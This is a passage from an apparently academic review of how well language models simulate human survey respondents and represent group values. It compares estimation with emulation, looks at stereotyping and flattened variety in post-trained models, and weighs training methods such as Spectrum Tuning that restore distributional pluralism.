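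For emulation, each model gave 100 free-text answers to each question without seeing the options. Another model then matched each answer to an option, and agreed with a human annotator 74% of the time. For estimation, the models saw the options and stated percentages. These are the average total variation distances:

| Model | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained |
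|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

The base versions were better at emulation in all three pairs and for every target. The post-trained versions were better at estimation in two pairs, but the 7B base version was narrowly better in the third. Claude Opus 4.6, which Grief-Albert and colleagues tested only on estimation, had the lowest error, 0.142.

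An equal split between the four options would have had an error of 0.271, so the base models' emulation was not much better than random answering by this measure. They beat the equal split in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On the Wasserstein distance they beat it in 20 of 21, so their wrong answers tended to be close to the right ones. The base models had some information about public opinion, but part of their lead over the post-trained models came from giving more varied answers.

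Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured how far apart the six groups' answers were. For each of the 15 pairs of groups, such as Democrats and Protestants, they compared the distance between the simulated groups with the distance between the real ones. The simulated distances averaged about 70% of the real ones in the base models and about twice the real ones in the post-trained models.

The base models were also better at ranking the pairs by how much they differed. Their correlations with the human ranking were 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models. But the difference was small for Olmo 3 32B, at 0.61 for the base model and 0.59 for the post-trained one.

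The 70% figure probably makes the base models look better than they are. About 80 to 90 of their 100 answers to each question were usable. With samples of that size, two simulated groups with identical underlying opinions would still be roughly 0.1 apart by chance.

Grief-Albert and colleagues interpret the doubling in post-trained models as stereotyping, but a model with accurate information about both groups could also produce it. Suppose Democrats answer a yes-or-no question 60/40 and Republicans answer it 40/60, a distance of 0.20. A model that always gives each group's most common answer would answer yes for every Democrat and no for every Republican, a distance of 1. The same model would show no difference between two groups that split 90/10 and 60/40. Exaggerated distances alone therefore can't show whether a model has inaccurate information about the groups or just gives each group's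 most common answer.

There is good evidence of such a habit. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that pairs of answers from the post-trained models shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word phrases as pairs from the base models, even with a sampling setting meant to increase variety. They suggest that a post-trained model answers as an assistant playing a Democrat, in line with Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, and that the extra persona narrows the range of answers. They also accept a simpler explanation, that post-training makes a model's output less random without involving any persona.

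The difference in prompts may also be part of the explanation. The base models continued an interview in which the participant had already said "I am a Democrat", while the post-trained models were told to answer as someone with that attribute. Lutz and colleagues had found that the interview format reduced stereotyped answers. A cleaner comparison would also give the post-trained models the interview.

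### Stated answers and chosen answers

A model that states accurate percentages for a group's answers may still not choose the answer it rated most common when it has to pick one. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) tested this in *Speak vs. Know*, using the World Values Survey. They asked three open models to state the percentages for a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions, and separately measured the models' next-token probabilities for the same question. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the one with the highest next-token probability. For instance, a model might state that most people in a country would answer "rather important", then answer "very important" when asked to respond as one of them.

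The stated percentages were much closer to the survey results overall. They averaged 0.84 to 0.88 on Santurkar and colleagues' alignment score, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the next-token probabilities. But the two methods were about equally accurate when Liu and colleagues looked only at the top answers and gave partial credit for near misses. The next-token probabilities were slightly better for Llama 3.1, and the stated percentages were slightly better for the other two models. The gap in alignment scores therefore may not mean that the models have information about a country's opinions but fail to use it when answering.

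The advantage of the stated percentages therefore came mostly from their spread. Liu and colleagues measured spread with normalised entropy, which is 0 if all the probability is on one option and 1 if it is split equally. People's answers averaged 0.77. With no country in the prompt, the models' stated percentages averaged 0.83 to 0.87, while their next-token probabilities averaged 0.17 to 0.51. On a survey where people disagree, a model can score well by stating fairly even percentages, whether or not it has information about the country.

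*Speak vs. Know* treats next-token probabilities as the model's behaviour, which is accurate only for multiple-choice questions in that format. Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided this method because models sometimes favour an option for its position in the list. Some of the 37% may come from that bias rather than a difference between what a model knows about a country and how it answers.

### High scores from flat distributions

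A tester can also mistake evenly spread answers for knowledge of a country. Suppose people in one country split 30/25/25/20 across a question's four options, and people in another split 70/20/7/3. Someone who knows nothing about either country and guesses 25% for every option will be 0.05 away from the first and 0.45 away from the second, so they will appear to understand the first country nine times as well.

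An earlier study by the same researchers had a similar result. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared the percentages stated by eight models with the answers of 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1's answers were closest to those of countries such as the United States and Chile, but also surprisingly close to Mongolia's. The researchers suggested that the model might have picked up indirect signals about Mongolia from regional media or from text in related languages.

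*Speak vs. Know* gives a less impressive explanation. Mongolian respondents spread their answers unusually evenly, so nearly even percentages will match them well. The table shows the scores of OLMo 3.1 32B with no country in the prompt, alongside the scores of an equal split:

| Country | Model | Equal split | Model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 0.092 |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.025 |
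| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.017 |

Mongolia ranked second of the 66 countries, almost level with the United States. But a guess split evenly among the answer options would earn most of that score, and Mongolia's advantage over such a guess is much closer to that of Myanmar, which ranked near the bottom. The prompt named no country, so the model gave the same percentages for all of them. Mongolia's high score could therefore show that the model's default answers resemble Mongolian ones, but not that the model can tell Mongolians from anyone else.

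Liu and colleagues propose mixing the stated percentages with the next-token probabilities, so that the top answer usually matches the one the model would choose. Across six models and three other datasets, this correction raised the share of matching top answers from 71.6% to 95.6%. It also increased the average distance from people's answers from 0.288 to 0.338, so the mixture describes the model's behaviour better but the survey results worse. With the correction, Mongolia fell from second to tenth for OLMo 3.1.

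Liu and colleagues tested whether the corrected scores better reflect cultural knowledge by comparing them with results on a separate test about food, celebrations and daily life. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the corrected scores correlated better with that test than the stated percentages did. This supports the correction, but only 11 countries, not including Mongolia, appeared in both datasets.

A simpler safeguard is to report how much a model improves on an uninformed guess. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 did much better for very liberal Americans than for very conservative ones, though its errors for the two groups were fairly close, at 0.119 and 0.174. Guessing an equal split would have given errors of 0.343 and 0.235, so the model improved on the guess by 0.224 for the first group and only 0.061 for the second.

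A stricter test compares a model's predictions for a group with the answers of the whole population. A model that has learned only what Americans in general think can predict Protestants' answers well without any information about Protestants in particular, because they make up a large part of the country. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) builds this comparison into the task by having a model predict how each group departs from a reference distribution. Imam trained an open model on more than 12 million published answer distributions from about 40 European countries. On opinion surveys, it got the direction of group differences right 84% of the time, about as often as Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. A flat distribution doesn't help on this task, because a model that gives every group the same answers predicts no differences between them.

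### From a good estimate to a group's values

When a current model produces accurate percentages for a group and clearly beats the available baselines, it must have information about that group, but what kind is an open question. The simplest explanation is that it memorized published results. The Pew survey that Grief-Albert and colleagues used dates from 2019, years before the models' training data ended.

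*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes an attempt to check for this. The researchers named a survey and a question and asked three models for the published figures, with the option of answering "unknown". The models declined all 180 times. When asked for the source of an estimate, they named the right survey or organisation in only 30 of 90 replies. This makes it less likely that the models were reproducing published tables, but a model can learn approximate survey results from many news reports without being able to identify the sources.

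Imam's results offer some evidence that the Claude models generalise. The specially trained model tied with them on the kinds of survey it was trained on, but the Claude models were more accurate on new questions. Those questions may still have been in Claude's training data, so the result doesn't rule out memorisation.

Generalisation to new questions wouldn't settle the matter either, because stereotypes can also predict answers to new questions. In Imam's study, even a statistical model based on demographic information got the direction of group differences right 77% of the time.

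Meister and colleagues found no significant difference between how well people estimated the opinions of their own group, such as Democrats describing Democrats, and how well they estimated those of other groups. Someone can hold a set of values and answer from them without knowing how many others would agree. Estimating a group's opinions well is therefore not necessary for being able to reason from its values, and it is not sufficient either.

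Emulation requires the model to answer as a particular person, but researchers usually score only the totals across these answers. A model can get the totals right while attributing answers to the wrong people, so emulation may be no better a test of reasoning from values than describing the group's opinions.

A researcher can turn estimating a group's opinion into a test of reasoning by changing a fact that the opinion depends on. In the earlier example, learning that car-free streets prevent no injuries should lower group A's verdict twice as much as group B's. Pollsters already run such experiments, giving random halves of a sample different information before asking the same question. A researcher could take an experiment newer than the model's training data, ask the model to estimate each group's answers with and without the new information, and compare the predicted changes with the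 real ones. The model could start from percentages it remembered from an ordinary poll, but it couldn't work out from those alone which group should change its mind more.

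## Stereotypes, variety within groups and links between answers

A model can match a group's answers to every question and still be wrong about which opinions go together. Suppose half the residents of a city want more car-free streets and half want lower speed limits. The table shows how many residents hold each combination of views, next to the answers of two imaginary models.

| | Residents | Model A | Model B |
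|---|---|---|---|
| Want both | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| Want only car-free streets | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Want only lower speed limits | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Want neither | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| Correlation between the two answers | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

Both models have a distance of 0 from the residents on each question. The last row shows how the models differ. With even splits, a quarter of people would want both if the two opinions were unrelated, so the correlation is (share who want both − 0.25) / 0.25. Model A's simulated residents form each opinion separately, while Model B's belong to one of two camps.

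Answers that depend on the same considerations would be linked in the way the residents' answers are. Both measures are meant to prevent injuries, so people who give a high weight to harm avoided will tend to support both. Model A's answers lack this link. Model B's answers turn it into a stereotype by leaving out real people who worry about injuries but doubt that a lower limit would prevent any. A benchmark that scores one question at a time can't distinguish the three columns.

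### Early criteria for simulated samples

Researchers who first proposed simulating survey respondents already wanted models to reproduce these links. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, set four criteria and tested GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020:

1. Readers cannot tell the model's answers from people's.
2. Readers can infer key parts of the respondent's background from the answers.
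3. The answers follow naturally from the profile in form, tone and content.
4. The relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour match those in human data.

Argyle and colleagues set no numerical thresholds and asked instead for repeated support across many groups, measures and data sources.

GPT-3 did well on the first two criteria. Real respondents and GPT-3 each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Readers judged 61.7% of the respondents' lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by a human. They correctly guessed the writer's party for 60.1% of the respondents' lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% by chance.

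GPT-3 also predicted the votes of real participants in American election surveys from their profiles, with 85% to 89% accuracy across three elections. But the profiles included party and ideology, which strongly predict votes on their own. Accuracy was 97% for strong partisans and only 53% to 62% for independents who leaned towards neither party.

The most demanding test, which concerned the fourth criterion, gave GPT-3 a person's real answers to eleven questions and had it predict the twelfth. Argyle and colleagues measured how strongly each given answer was associated with the predicted one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared this with the same association among people. The average difference was only −0.026, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Also, because eleven of the twelve answers came from a real person, GPT-3 never had to produce a whole set of opinions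 that fitted together.

*Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) separately scores how well simulations match the answers to each question, the correlations between answers, and "transfer", meaning that a trait predicts an outcome as strongly in simulated people as in real ones. A link counts as transferred only if it is clearly present in the simulation, has the same direction as in real people and shows no detectable difference in strength. Noisy results count as indeterminate, so a link can't pass just because the sample is too small to reveal a difference.

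### Links between answers across ten groups

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that matches a group's totals on each question also reproduces the links between answers. It compared two ways of steering Phi-3-mini, a small post-trained model. One was a persona prompt, and the other was OpinionGPT, a set of add-on modules each trained on posts from Reddit forums for one group, such as r/AskAGerman. The ten groups were men, women, people over 30, old people, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and Middle Easterners. For each group, both versions answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times.

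OpinionGPT matched the totals better, with an average distance of 0.198 from the real groups, compared with 0.219 for persona prompts. It improved on the unsteered model for all ten groups, while persona prompts improved on it for all except liberals. Persona prompts also made the answers less varied. When prompted to answer as a liberal, the model gave the same answer every time on 17 of the questions. But OpinionGPT often showed more disagreement within a group than the survey did.

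To measure the links, Williams and colleagues averaged each group's answers to each question, then correlated these averages across the ten groups for every pair of questions. If the groups that care most about family also respect authority most, those two questions have a positive correlation. They left out 18 questions whose options have no natural order, which left about 15,000 pairs. Finally, they correlated the simulated table of links with the human one, first for single questions and then for 12 broad topics.

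| | Match with human links, questions | Match with human links, topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Human averages, shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the survey against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

OpinionGPT matched people's answers to single questions more closely than persona prompts did, but it matched the pattern linking those answers less closely. Persona prompts still did very poorly on that pattern, with a correlation of 0.158, which accounts for about 2.5% of the variation. On a second measure, the typical size of the error in each correlation, OpinionGPT did slightly better on single questions (0.638 against 0.679). The results are stronger evidence that both methods fail than that one is worse than the other.

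Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT's separate modules may diverge, whereas a model with persona prompts answers for every group from one shared representation. This could explain why OpinionGPT represents each group fairly accurately but loses the relations between groups. But the modules were also trained on data from Reddit users, who differ from survey respondents in many ways, and this alone could have disrupted those relations.

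Each of these correlations is based on only ten averages and shows how groups differ, but not which opinions go together in one person. Phi-3-mini is also a weak choice for this test because reversing the order of the answer options shifted its average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Williams and colleagues did mix both orders to limit this effect.

### Simulated people who follow the party line

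Individual respondents and much newer models give a different picture of the fault. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and GPT-6.1-Sol the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys. They compared the simulated answers with the human ones:

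- Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in people.
- Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers.
- The spread of opinion within each party was 41% to 91% of the human spread.

These simulated publics resemble Model B. Political scientists have long argued that most people form opinions issue by issue, and that only those who follow politics closely hold a consistent ideology. The models gave nearly every simulated person a consistent ideology, which fits the exaggerated differences between groups seen in other post-trained models.

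GPT-6.1-Sol had the most extreme figure on every measure. It also answered all of a person's questions in one reply, while the other two models answered each question separately. Its earlier answers may have influenced its later ones, so the comparison doesn't show that stronger models stereotype more.

### Members and outsiders

If a model gives each group one typical set of opinions, it matters whether those opinions come from the group's members or from outsiders. Internet text rarely states its author's race or disability, and text that mentions "a blind person" is often written by people who are not blind. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) therefore predicted, in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, that models would describe groups the way outsiders do.

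Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 Americans for a study of 16 identities. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others, the outsiders, answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered with persona prompts. Wang and colleagues removed words that named the identity, then used six measures of similarity to test whether the model's answers were closer to those of group members or those of outsiders. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the model's answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders.

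| Persona | "What is it like to be…?" (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On political questions, the Generation Z (27 of 48) and female (26 of 48) personas also sounded more like outsiders' imitations. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 wrote as a person with impaired vision that it could not fully see the crowds at the border, as if blindness coloured every opinion, which a sighted person might imagine. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, and personas barely changed the answers to that task. The six measures all use the same answers, so a result of 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than 23 separate experiments would be.

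Wang and colleagues also found *flattening*, meaning that a model gives less varied answers than the group's real members. This held for nearly every model, group and measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of five possible positions. The models' non-binary personas kept describing people who ignored their pronouns, while one real participant explained that they used both "he" and "they". Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, didn't solve the problem. By the time GPT-4 matched people on one of four measures of variety, it was writing nonsense, and it still fell short on the other three.

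They attribute flattening to training that rewards the most likely text, and conclude that newer models trained in the same way will have the same problem. This part of the argument is doubtful, because training a model to predict text also rewards rare answers. Post-training is a more likely cause, and all four of their models had undergone it.

A common reply to the outsider test is that people fail it too. The imitations came from ordinary participants, so the models were making mistakes that people make about groups they don't belong to. In Meister and colleagues' study, human guessers were also no better than GPT-4 at estimating a group's opinions. Someone who wrongly thinks that blindness shapes views on immigration still has plenty of organised knowledge of what people value, such as safety and fairness. Outsider-like answers are therefore evidence that a model represents one group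 inaccurately, but much weaker evidence that it has no value representation at all. The reply does little to defend replacing a group's members with a model, which is what Wang and colleagues mainly criticised.

### Wording and answer format

Better prompts reduce some of these errors. When Wang and colleagues replaced "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers usually moved closer to those of real members of the group, though names helped less for White personas.

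In Lutz and colleagues' study of prompt wording, names reduced stereotypes in self-descriptions but did not always improve survey answers. With OLMo-2-7B, the best of the five models, the average Wasserstein distance from real opinions was about 0.14 when the prompt assigned a race and gender directly. An interview format reduced this distance to 0.12, but with surnames it stayed at 0.14 in every format. Random answers scored 0.25. Wording also affected the language of the reply. Although every prompt was in English, models wrote up to 10.5% of Hispanic personas' self-descriptions in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups. With names, the rate dropped to almost zero.

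Llama 3.3 70B scored worse than random answers in the same study, even though it was good at identifying the majority opinion. In 88% of cases it gave a single option a probability above 0.999. Its low score comes far more from this failure to spread probability across the options than from errors about the majority view.

Changing the format of a test can shift a model's answers by more than the typical variation between countries. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for a number instead of the option's full text. These changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between real countries on the same scale. A tester could therefore mistake an effect of the format for a cultural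 leaning.

Khan and colleagues then prompted the models to answer as people from 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from each other. With an automatically optimised prompt that included example answers, the ratio fell to 1.94, which suggests that much of the original error came from the prompt. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from other countries are better stand-ins for a country than any of these models. The ratio may exaggerate the problem, because it compares each model's near-deterministic answers with a figure that summarises many people, and a single German could also be far from the German average.

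In another experiment, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. The model ranked some countries above others when the scale had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when it had one. Khan and colleagues attribute the ranking to the forced choice. The neutral option could also hide a slight preference, as it can in people, but neither format alone shows that GPT-4o holds a stable ranking of human lives.

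They also tested whether a few cultural dimensions are enough to show how countries group on all six dimensions of a standard framework. With only one or two dimensions, the groupings were close to random for both real countries and models. A model that resembles Japan on one dimension but not on another is therefore not obviously unhuman.

A model's size can affect its answers more than the wording of the prompt does. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked models to state the probability that a traveller would choose each of 300 airports. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between Llama models of different sizes was 0.36 to 0.50, compared with only 0.13 to 0.33 when the prompt was changed. Travel choices are not values, but the result suggests that the prompt is not responsible for every wrong distribution.

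### Restoring variety

The obvious remedy for simulated people who are too alike is to add randomness, and Bang and colleagues show why this can mislead. Random answers weaken every correlation. A standard formula from psychological testing describes the effect:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2)

Reliability here is the correlation between people's answers to the same question on two occasions. Two opinions might correlate at 0.3 in a human survey and at 0.6 in a simulation with perfectly stable answers. If randomness cuts the reliability of both simulated answers to 0.5, their correlation falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The simulation then appears to match the survey, but only because the simulated people answer the same question inconsistently.

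This happened with Qwen. Higher temperatures, invented life stories and instructions to avoid stereotypes brought the correlations closer to human ones, but reliability was only 33% to 59% of the human level. When real respondents answered the same questions ten days apart, 8.1% of their answers crossed the middle of the scale, compared with 14.9% to 18.1% for the simulated people.

Bang and colleagues' alternative, *latent-predisposition personas*, gives each simulated person lasting traits. The prompt states how closely the person follows politics, how important they consider six values based on Schwartz's theory, and how their views on each issue differ from those of people with similar politics. One strong Democrat, for instance, is somewhat more conservative than similar people on climate and noticeably more liberal on banks. Simulated people who follow politics less have more of these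 differences. The researchers draw the traits at random, sharpen the model's probabilities so that each person answers consistently, and adjust the totals to match survey results for each party.

At 90% of human reliability, these personas had the smallest error in their correlations in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. With Qwen on the first survey, the error was 1.65, about halfway between the 2.15 of the best alternative and the 1.10 between two samples of real people. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the error fell from 3.91 to 2.47 when the researchers adjusted only the overall totals, but rose from 1.91 to 2.22 when they adjusted the totals for each party. GPT-6.1-Sol applied a stated deviation to every question on that issue, which made those answers too similar.

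The gain is only weak evidence that the models represent values, because the researchers supplied the variety in the prompts. Stating a person's deviations on three of the five issues barely reduced how closely Qwen's answers on the other two correlated with the rest. That correlation was 1.53 times as high as in people's answers, compared with 1.55 times when the prompt stated no deviations. Stating the six values reduced the error on Qwen but increased it on Gemma.

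One comparison is more favourable to the models. Bang and colleagues used arithmetic to add the same deviations to ordinary personas' answers, instead of putting them in the prompt. This worked almost as well as the full method on Qwen (1.74 against 1.65) but much worse on Gemma (2.46 against 1.70). Gemma must have used the descriptions in a way that the arithmetic couldn't reproduce.

Models may also make mistakes when they combine traits. In *NepPlural*, Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026) had three frontier models adopt personas from a Nepali debate about emigration, defined by four traits such as a person's motive and emotional tone. Human judges found that the models expressed single traits correctly 59% to 77% of the time but full personas only 33% of the time. But mistakes on single traits could explain the whole drop, because a model that got each trait right independently at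 those rates would get all four right only 12% to 35% of the time.

Bang and colleagues also came close to testing reasoning from changed information. In an earlier experiment, people read a message about crime, terrorism, health care or the economy before rating government spending in five areas. Qwen's ordinary personas largely reproduced which messages affected which opinions, with a correlation of 0.85, but they reacted about six times as strongly as people did to the topic of the message. The new personas reacted about four times as strongly. The comparison covers the public as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the model reproduced differences between groups in how strongly they reacted.

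### Errors of representation and errors of elicitation

An error counts against only the method of elicitation if the same model does better when a tester asks for the same information in another way. By this rule, the errors have quite different weight:

| Error | Relevant evidence | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all probability on one option | Llama 3.3 70B still identified majority opinions | The method of elicitation |
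| Answers that depend on the order or format of options | The group's values are the same in every format | The method, and any conclusion from a single format |
| Too little variety within a group | Lasting traits in the prompt restored some of it | Mainly the method, though the prompt supplied the traits |
| Answers that resemble outsiders' imitations | Names helped for some groups | The accuracy of the model's picture of that group |
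| Wrong links between answers | The error remained after researchers corrected each party's totals | Possibly the way the model organises values |

Wrong links between answers are the most serious of these errors, because a model that derived opinions from shared considerations should get those links roughly right. The errors could still come from how the model emulates people. Ma and Powell (2025), cited by Bang and colleagues, found that models predict associations between attitudes fairly well at the aggregate level. A model may therefore have information about which opinions go together but fail to use it when it answers as one person after another. However, a value representation also has to be usable in new cases, so a model that can describe a link without applying it meets only half of that definition.

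## Experiments that change the model to make it more pluralistic

Rewording a prompt can reveal information that a model wasn't using. Even if every wording fails, the model may still have the information in a form that prompts can't reach. Further training is another way to check. Suppose a model answers badly for Mongolians. If light training on coin flips, haikus and film ratings makes those answers more accurate, the model probably had the information already, because the training material contained nothing about Mongolians. If the answers improve only after training on Mongolian newspapers or survey results, the model may have lacked the information before.

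The main objection is that training can teach shortcuts. Suppose 60% of a group says yes to a question and 40% says no, while the model gives yes a probability of 98%. Its total variation distance from the group is 0.38. Training that only makes the model less certain might bring it to 65/35, a distance of 0.05, though it has learned nothing about the group. If the model had started at 2/98, a similar loss of certainty, to 35/65, would cut the distance from 0.58 to 0.25, but the model would still rank the wrong answer first. A tester therefore needs to check whether training changes which answer the model ranks first, and whether it helps more than just making the model less certain.

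Improvement after training on a community's own texts is also ambiguous. The training might only make a model output views it had already learned but left out by default, like the traditional replies in Zhang and colleagues' study.

### What post-training removes

Developers already change a model's pluralism whenever they post-train it. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues tested how closely base and post-trained models from the LLaMA, Gemma and GPT-3 families matched human answers to a personality questionnaire and to GlobalOpinionQA questions, using answers from Japan, the United States and Germany for the latter. The base model was closer to the human answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. For Gemma 7B, the Jensen–Shannon distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51 after post-training.

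The exception was GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. OpenAI had withdrawn the original models, and Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that the two versions they tested were a before-and-after pair.

These models are all old now, but Grief-Albert and colleagues found that newer base models have the same advantage at emulation. The base models of 2024 were not good matches either. Every one was further from both the Japanese and the American answers than the two countries' answers were from each other (0.26).

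Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, suggested that post-training had moved the seemingly lost variety from many short replies into one long reply. They gave 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to Llama 2 7B and its chat version, sampled five replies to each, and had GPT-4 sort the replies into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly took one side. The chat model mostly presented both, and did so consistently, so its five replies resembled each other more.

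They also looked for useful content that the chat model had dropped. On open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base reply was and how much of it the chat reply covered. It tended to rate base replies as unhelpful when they contained content missing from the chat reply, for example because they were off topic. This is reasonable evidence that little useful content disappeared, though a judge trained to prefer conventional answers might also rate an unusual opinion as unhelpful. The base replies were also much shorter on the controversial questions, averaging 37 words compared with 412 for the chat replies, so the base model had little room to present two sides.

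Lake and colleagues also made the base model behave like the chat model without training it. Three example questions with good answers moved it towards "both". With better examples and hints about the content, its replies resembled the chat model's as closely as the chat model's replies resembled each other. The hints supplied some of the replies' content, but the result suggests that post-training mostly selects from what the base model could already write.

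This can't explain the losses that Sorensen and colleagues measured, because their questions were multiple-choice, and a model that has to pick one option can't include two views in its answer. Post-training can therefore increase Overton pluralism in long replies while reducing distributional pluralism in short ones.

### Light training on mixed tasks

*Spectrum Tuning* most closely resembles the test with coin flips and haikus. Its task collection, Spectrum Suite, contains more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, none of which has only one correct answer. Some tasks consist of one person's survey answers, film ratings or judgements of what counts as hate speech. Others are lists of interchangeable items, such as baby names and haikus, or random draws from a described distribution.

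Each training example contains a description of the task followed by several outputs in random order. For a survey, the description might concern one respondent, and each output is that person's answer to a question. The model learns only from the outputs, and its loss on each one is

loss = −log p(output | description, earlier outputs)

The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of real answers. For later outputs, it does best by also updating on the outputs it has already seen. The researchers call this ability to update *in-context steerability*. They distinguish it from using examples to show a model which task to perform, such as translation, where the right answer doesn't depend on whose answers came before.

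Ordinary post-training had weakened this ability. Across 76 comparisons on categorical tasks, instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than their base versions in 35 and more accurate in only 7. But instruction tuning helped more often than it hurt on eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which were also given with examples. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning gives models strong expectations that examples can't easily override, perhaps because it focuses on tasks with one right answer.

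They then trained three base models for a single pass over about 38,800 sequences and tested them on tasks from sources that were not in the training set. On the multiple-choice tasks, the trained models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other, but their accuracy was equal in 10, better in 3 and worse in 2. On free-text tasks, they usually matched the base models.

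One of the held-out tasks was to predict a person's next answer in the World Values Survey from up to 21 earlier ones. Each cell gives the loss, then the accuracy:

| | Base | Instruction-tuned | Trained on Spectrum Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.50, 42.1% | 4.10, 40.4% | 1.36, 42.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.74, 41.1% | 4.35, 40.6% | 1.48, 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.57, 41.6% | 1.76, 39.4% | 1.42, 41.7% |

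The differences in loss are much larger than those in accuracy. With natural logarithms, Gemma's loss of 4.10 after instruction tuning corresponds to a typical probability of under 2% for the answer the person really gave, compared with 26% after training on Spectrum Suite. The instruction-tuned Gemma still picked the right answer almost as often, so most of what the new training restored was a sensible level of uncertainty. The scores also average over different numbers of earlier answers, so they don't separate what a model learned about the individual from what it gained by knowing what people usually say.

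The most relevant result for value representation comes from a variation on the main experiment. The researchers also started from the instruction-tuned models. This table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distributions on seven held-out datasets, most of them human answers:

| Starting model | Further training | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 0.083 |
| Instruction-tuned | None | 0.228 |
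| Base | 38,800 sequences from Spectrum Suite | 0.069 |
| Instruction-tuned | The same sequences | 0.069 |
| Base | 3,900 sequences from Spectrum Suite | 0.086 |
| Base | 3,900 sequences from tests with one right answer | 0.111 |

The instruction-tuned models ended up as close to the targets as models that had never been instruction-tuned. Instruction tuning very likely hadn't erased their information about public opinion, because a small training set on other questions would be unlikely to restore all of it.

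The training tasks are still related to the test. Spectrum Suite's training portion includes 3,000 sequences of individual answers from OpinionQA, more than 7,000 sequences of votes in online public consultations, and material from PRISM and ValuePrism. The questions in GlobalOpinionQA were held out, but many come from Pew, like those in OpinionQA, so the models could have learned how answers to Pew questions are usually distributed.

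In the urn task, which was also held out of training, the target probabilities follow from the prompt, so a model needs no information about people. Training cut the base Gemma's divergence from 0.071 to 0.021 on this task, but only from 0.094 to 0.077 on GlobalOpinionQA. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a better general ability to turn a described chance into matching probabilities. GPT-4 lacked this ability in Meister and colleagues' test with a biased coin. A cleaner experiment would start from an instruction-tuned model, remove every opinion source from the training set and test the model on GlobalOpinionQA.

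The trained models regained this variety, but they followed instructions about as poorly as base models. The trained Gemma model scored 41% on a standard instruction-following test, compared with 81% for the instruction-tuned version. All three models were small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

### Training on survey answers

A more direct approach is to train a model on the survey results. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) thought this was promising but didn't know how well it would carry over to new questions. Jo (2026) tested this in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, using Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Jo trained it on 70% of the questions in OpinionQA, used 15% to choose the best version and held out the remaining 15%.

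The average Wasserstein distance from people's answers was 0.22 before training, and 0.13 on the held-out questions afterwards. Jo also tested the effect of softening alone by adjusting the model's temperature, which can't change how it ranks the answers. With the single temperature that worked best across the training questions, the distance fell to 0.17. More than half of the improvement therefore required no information about what Americans think. The rest required changes that differed between questions, which is better evidence of learning, though a bias towards certain option letters could produce some of it.

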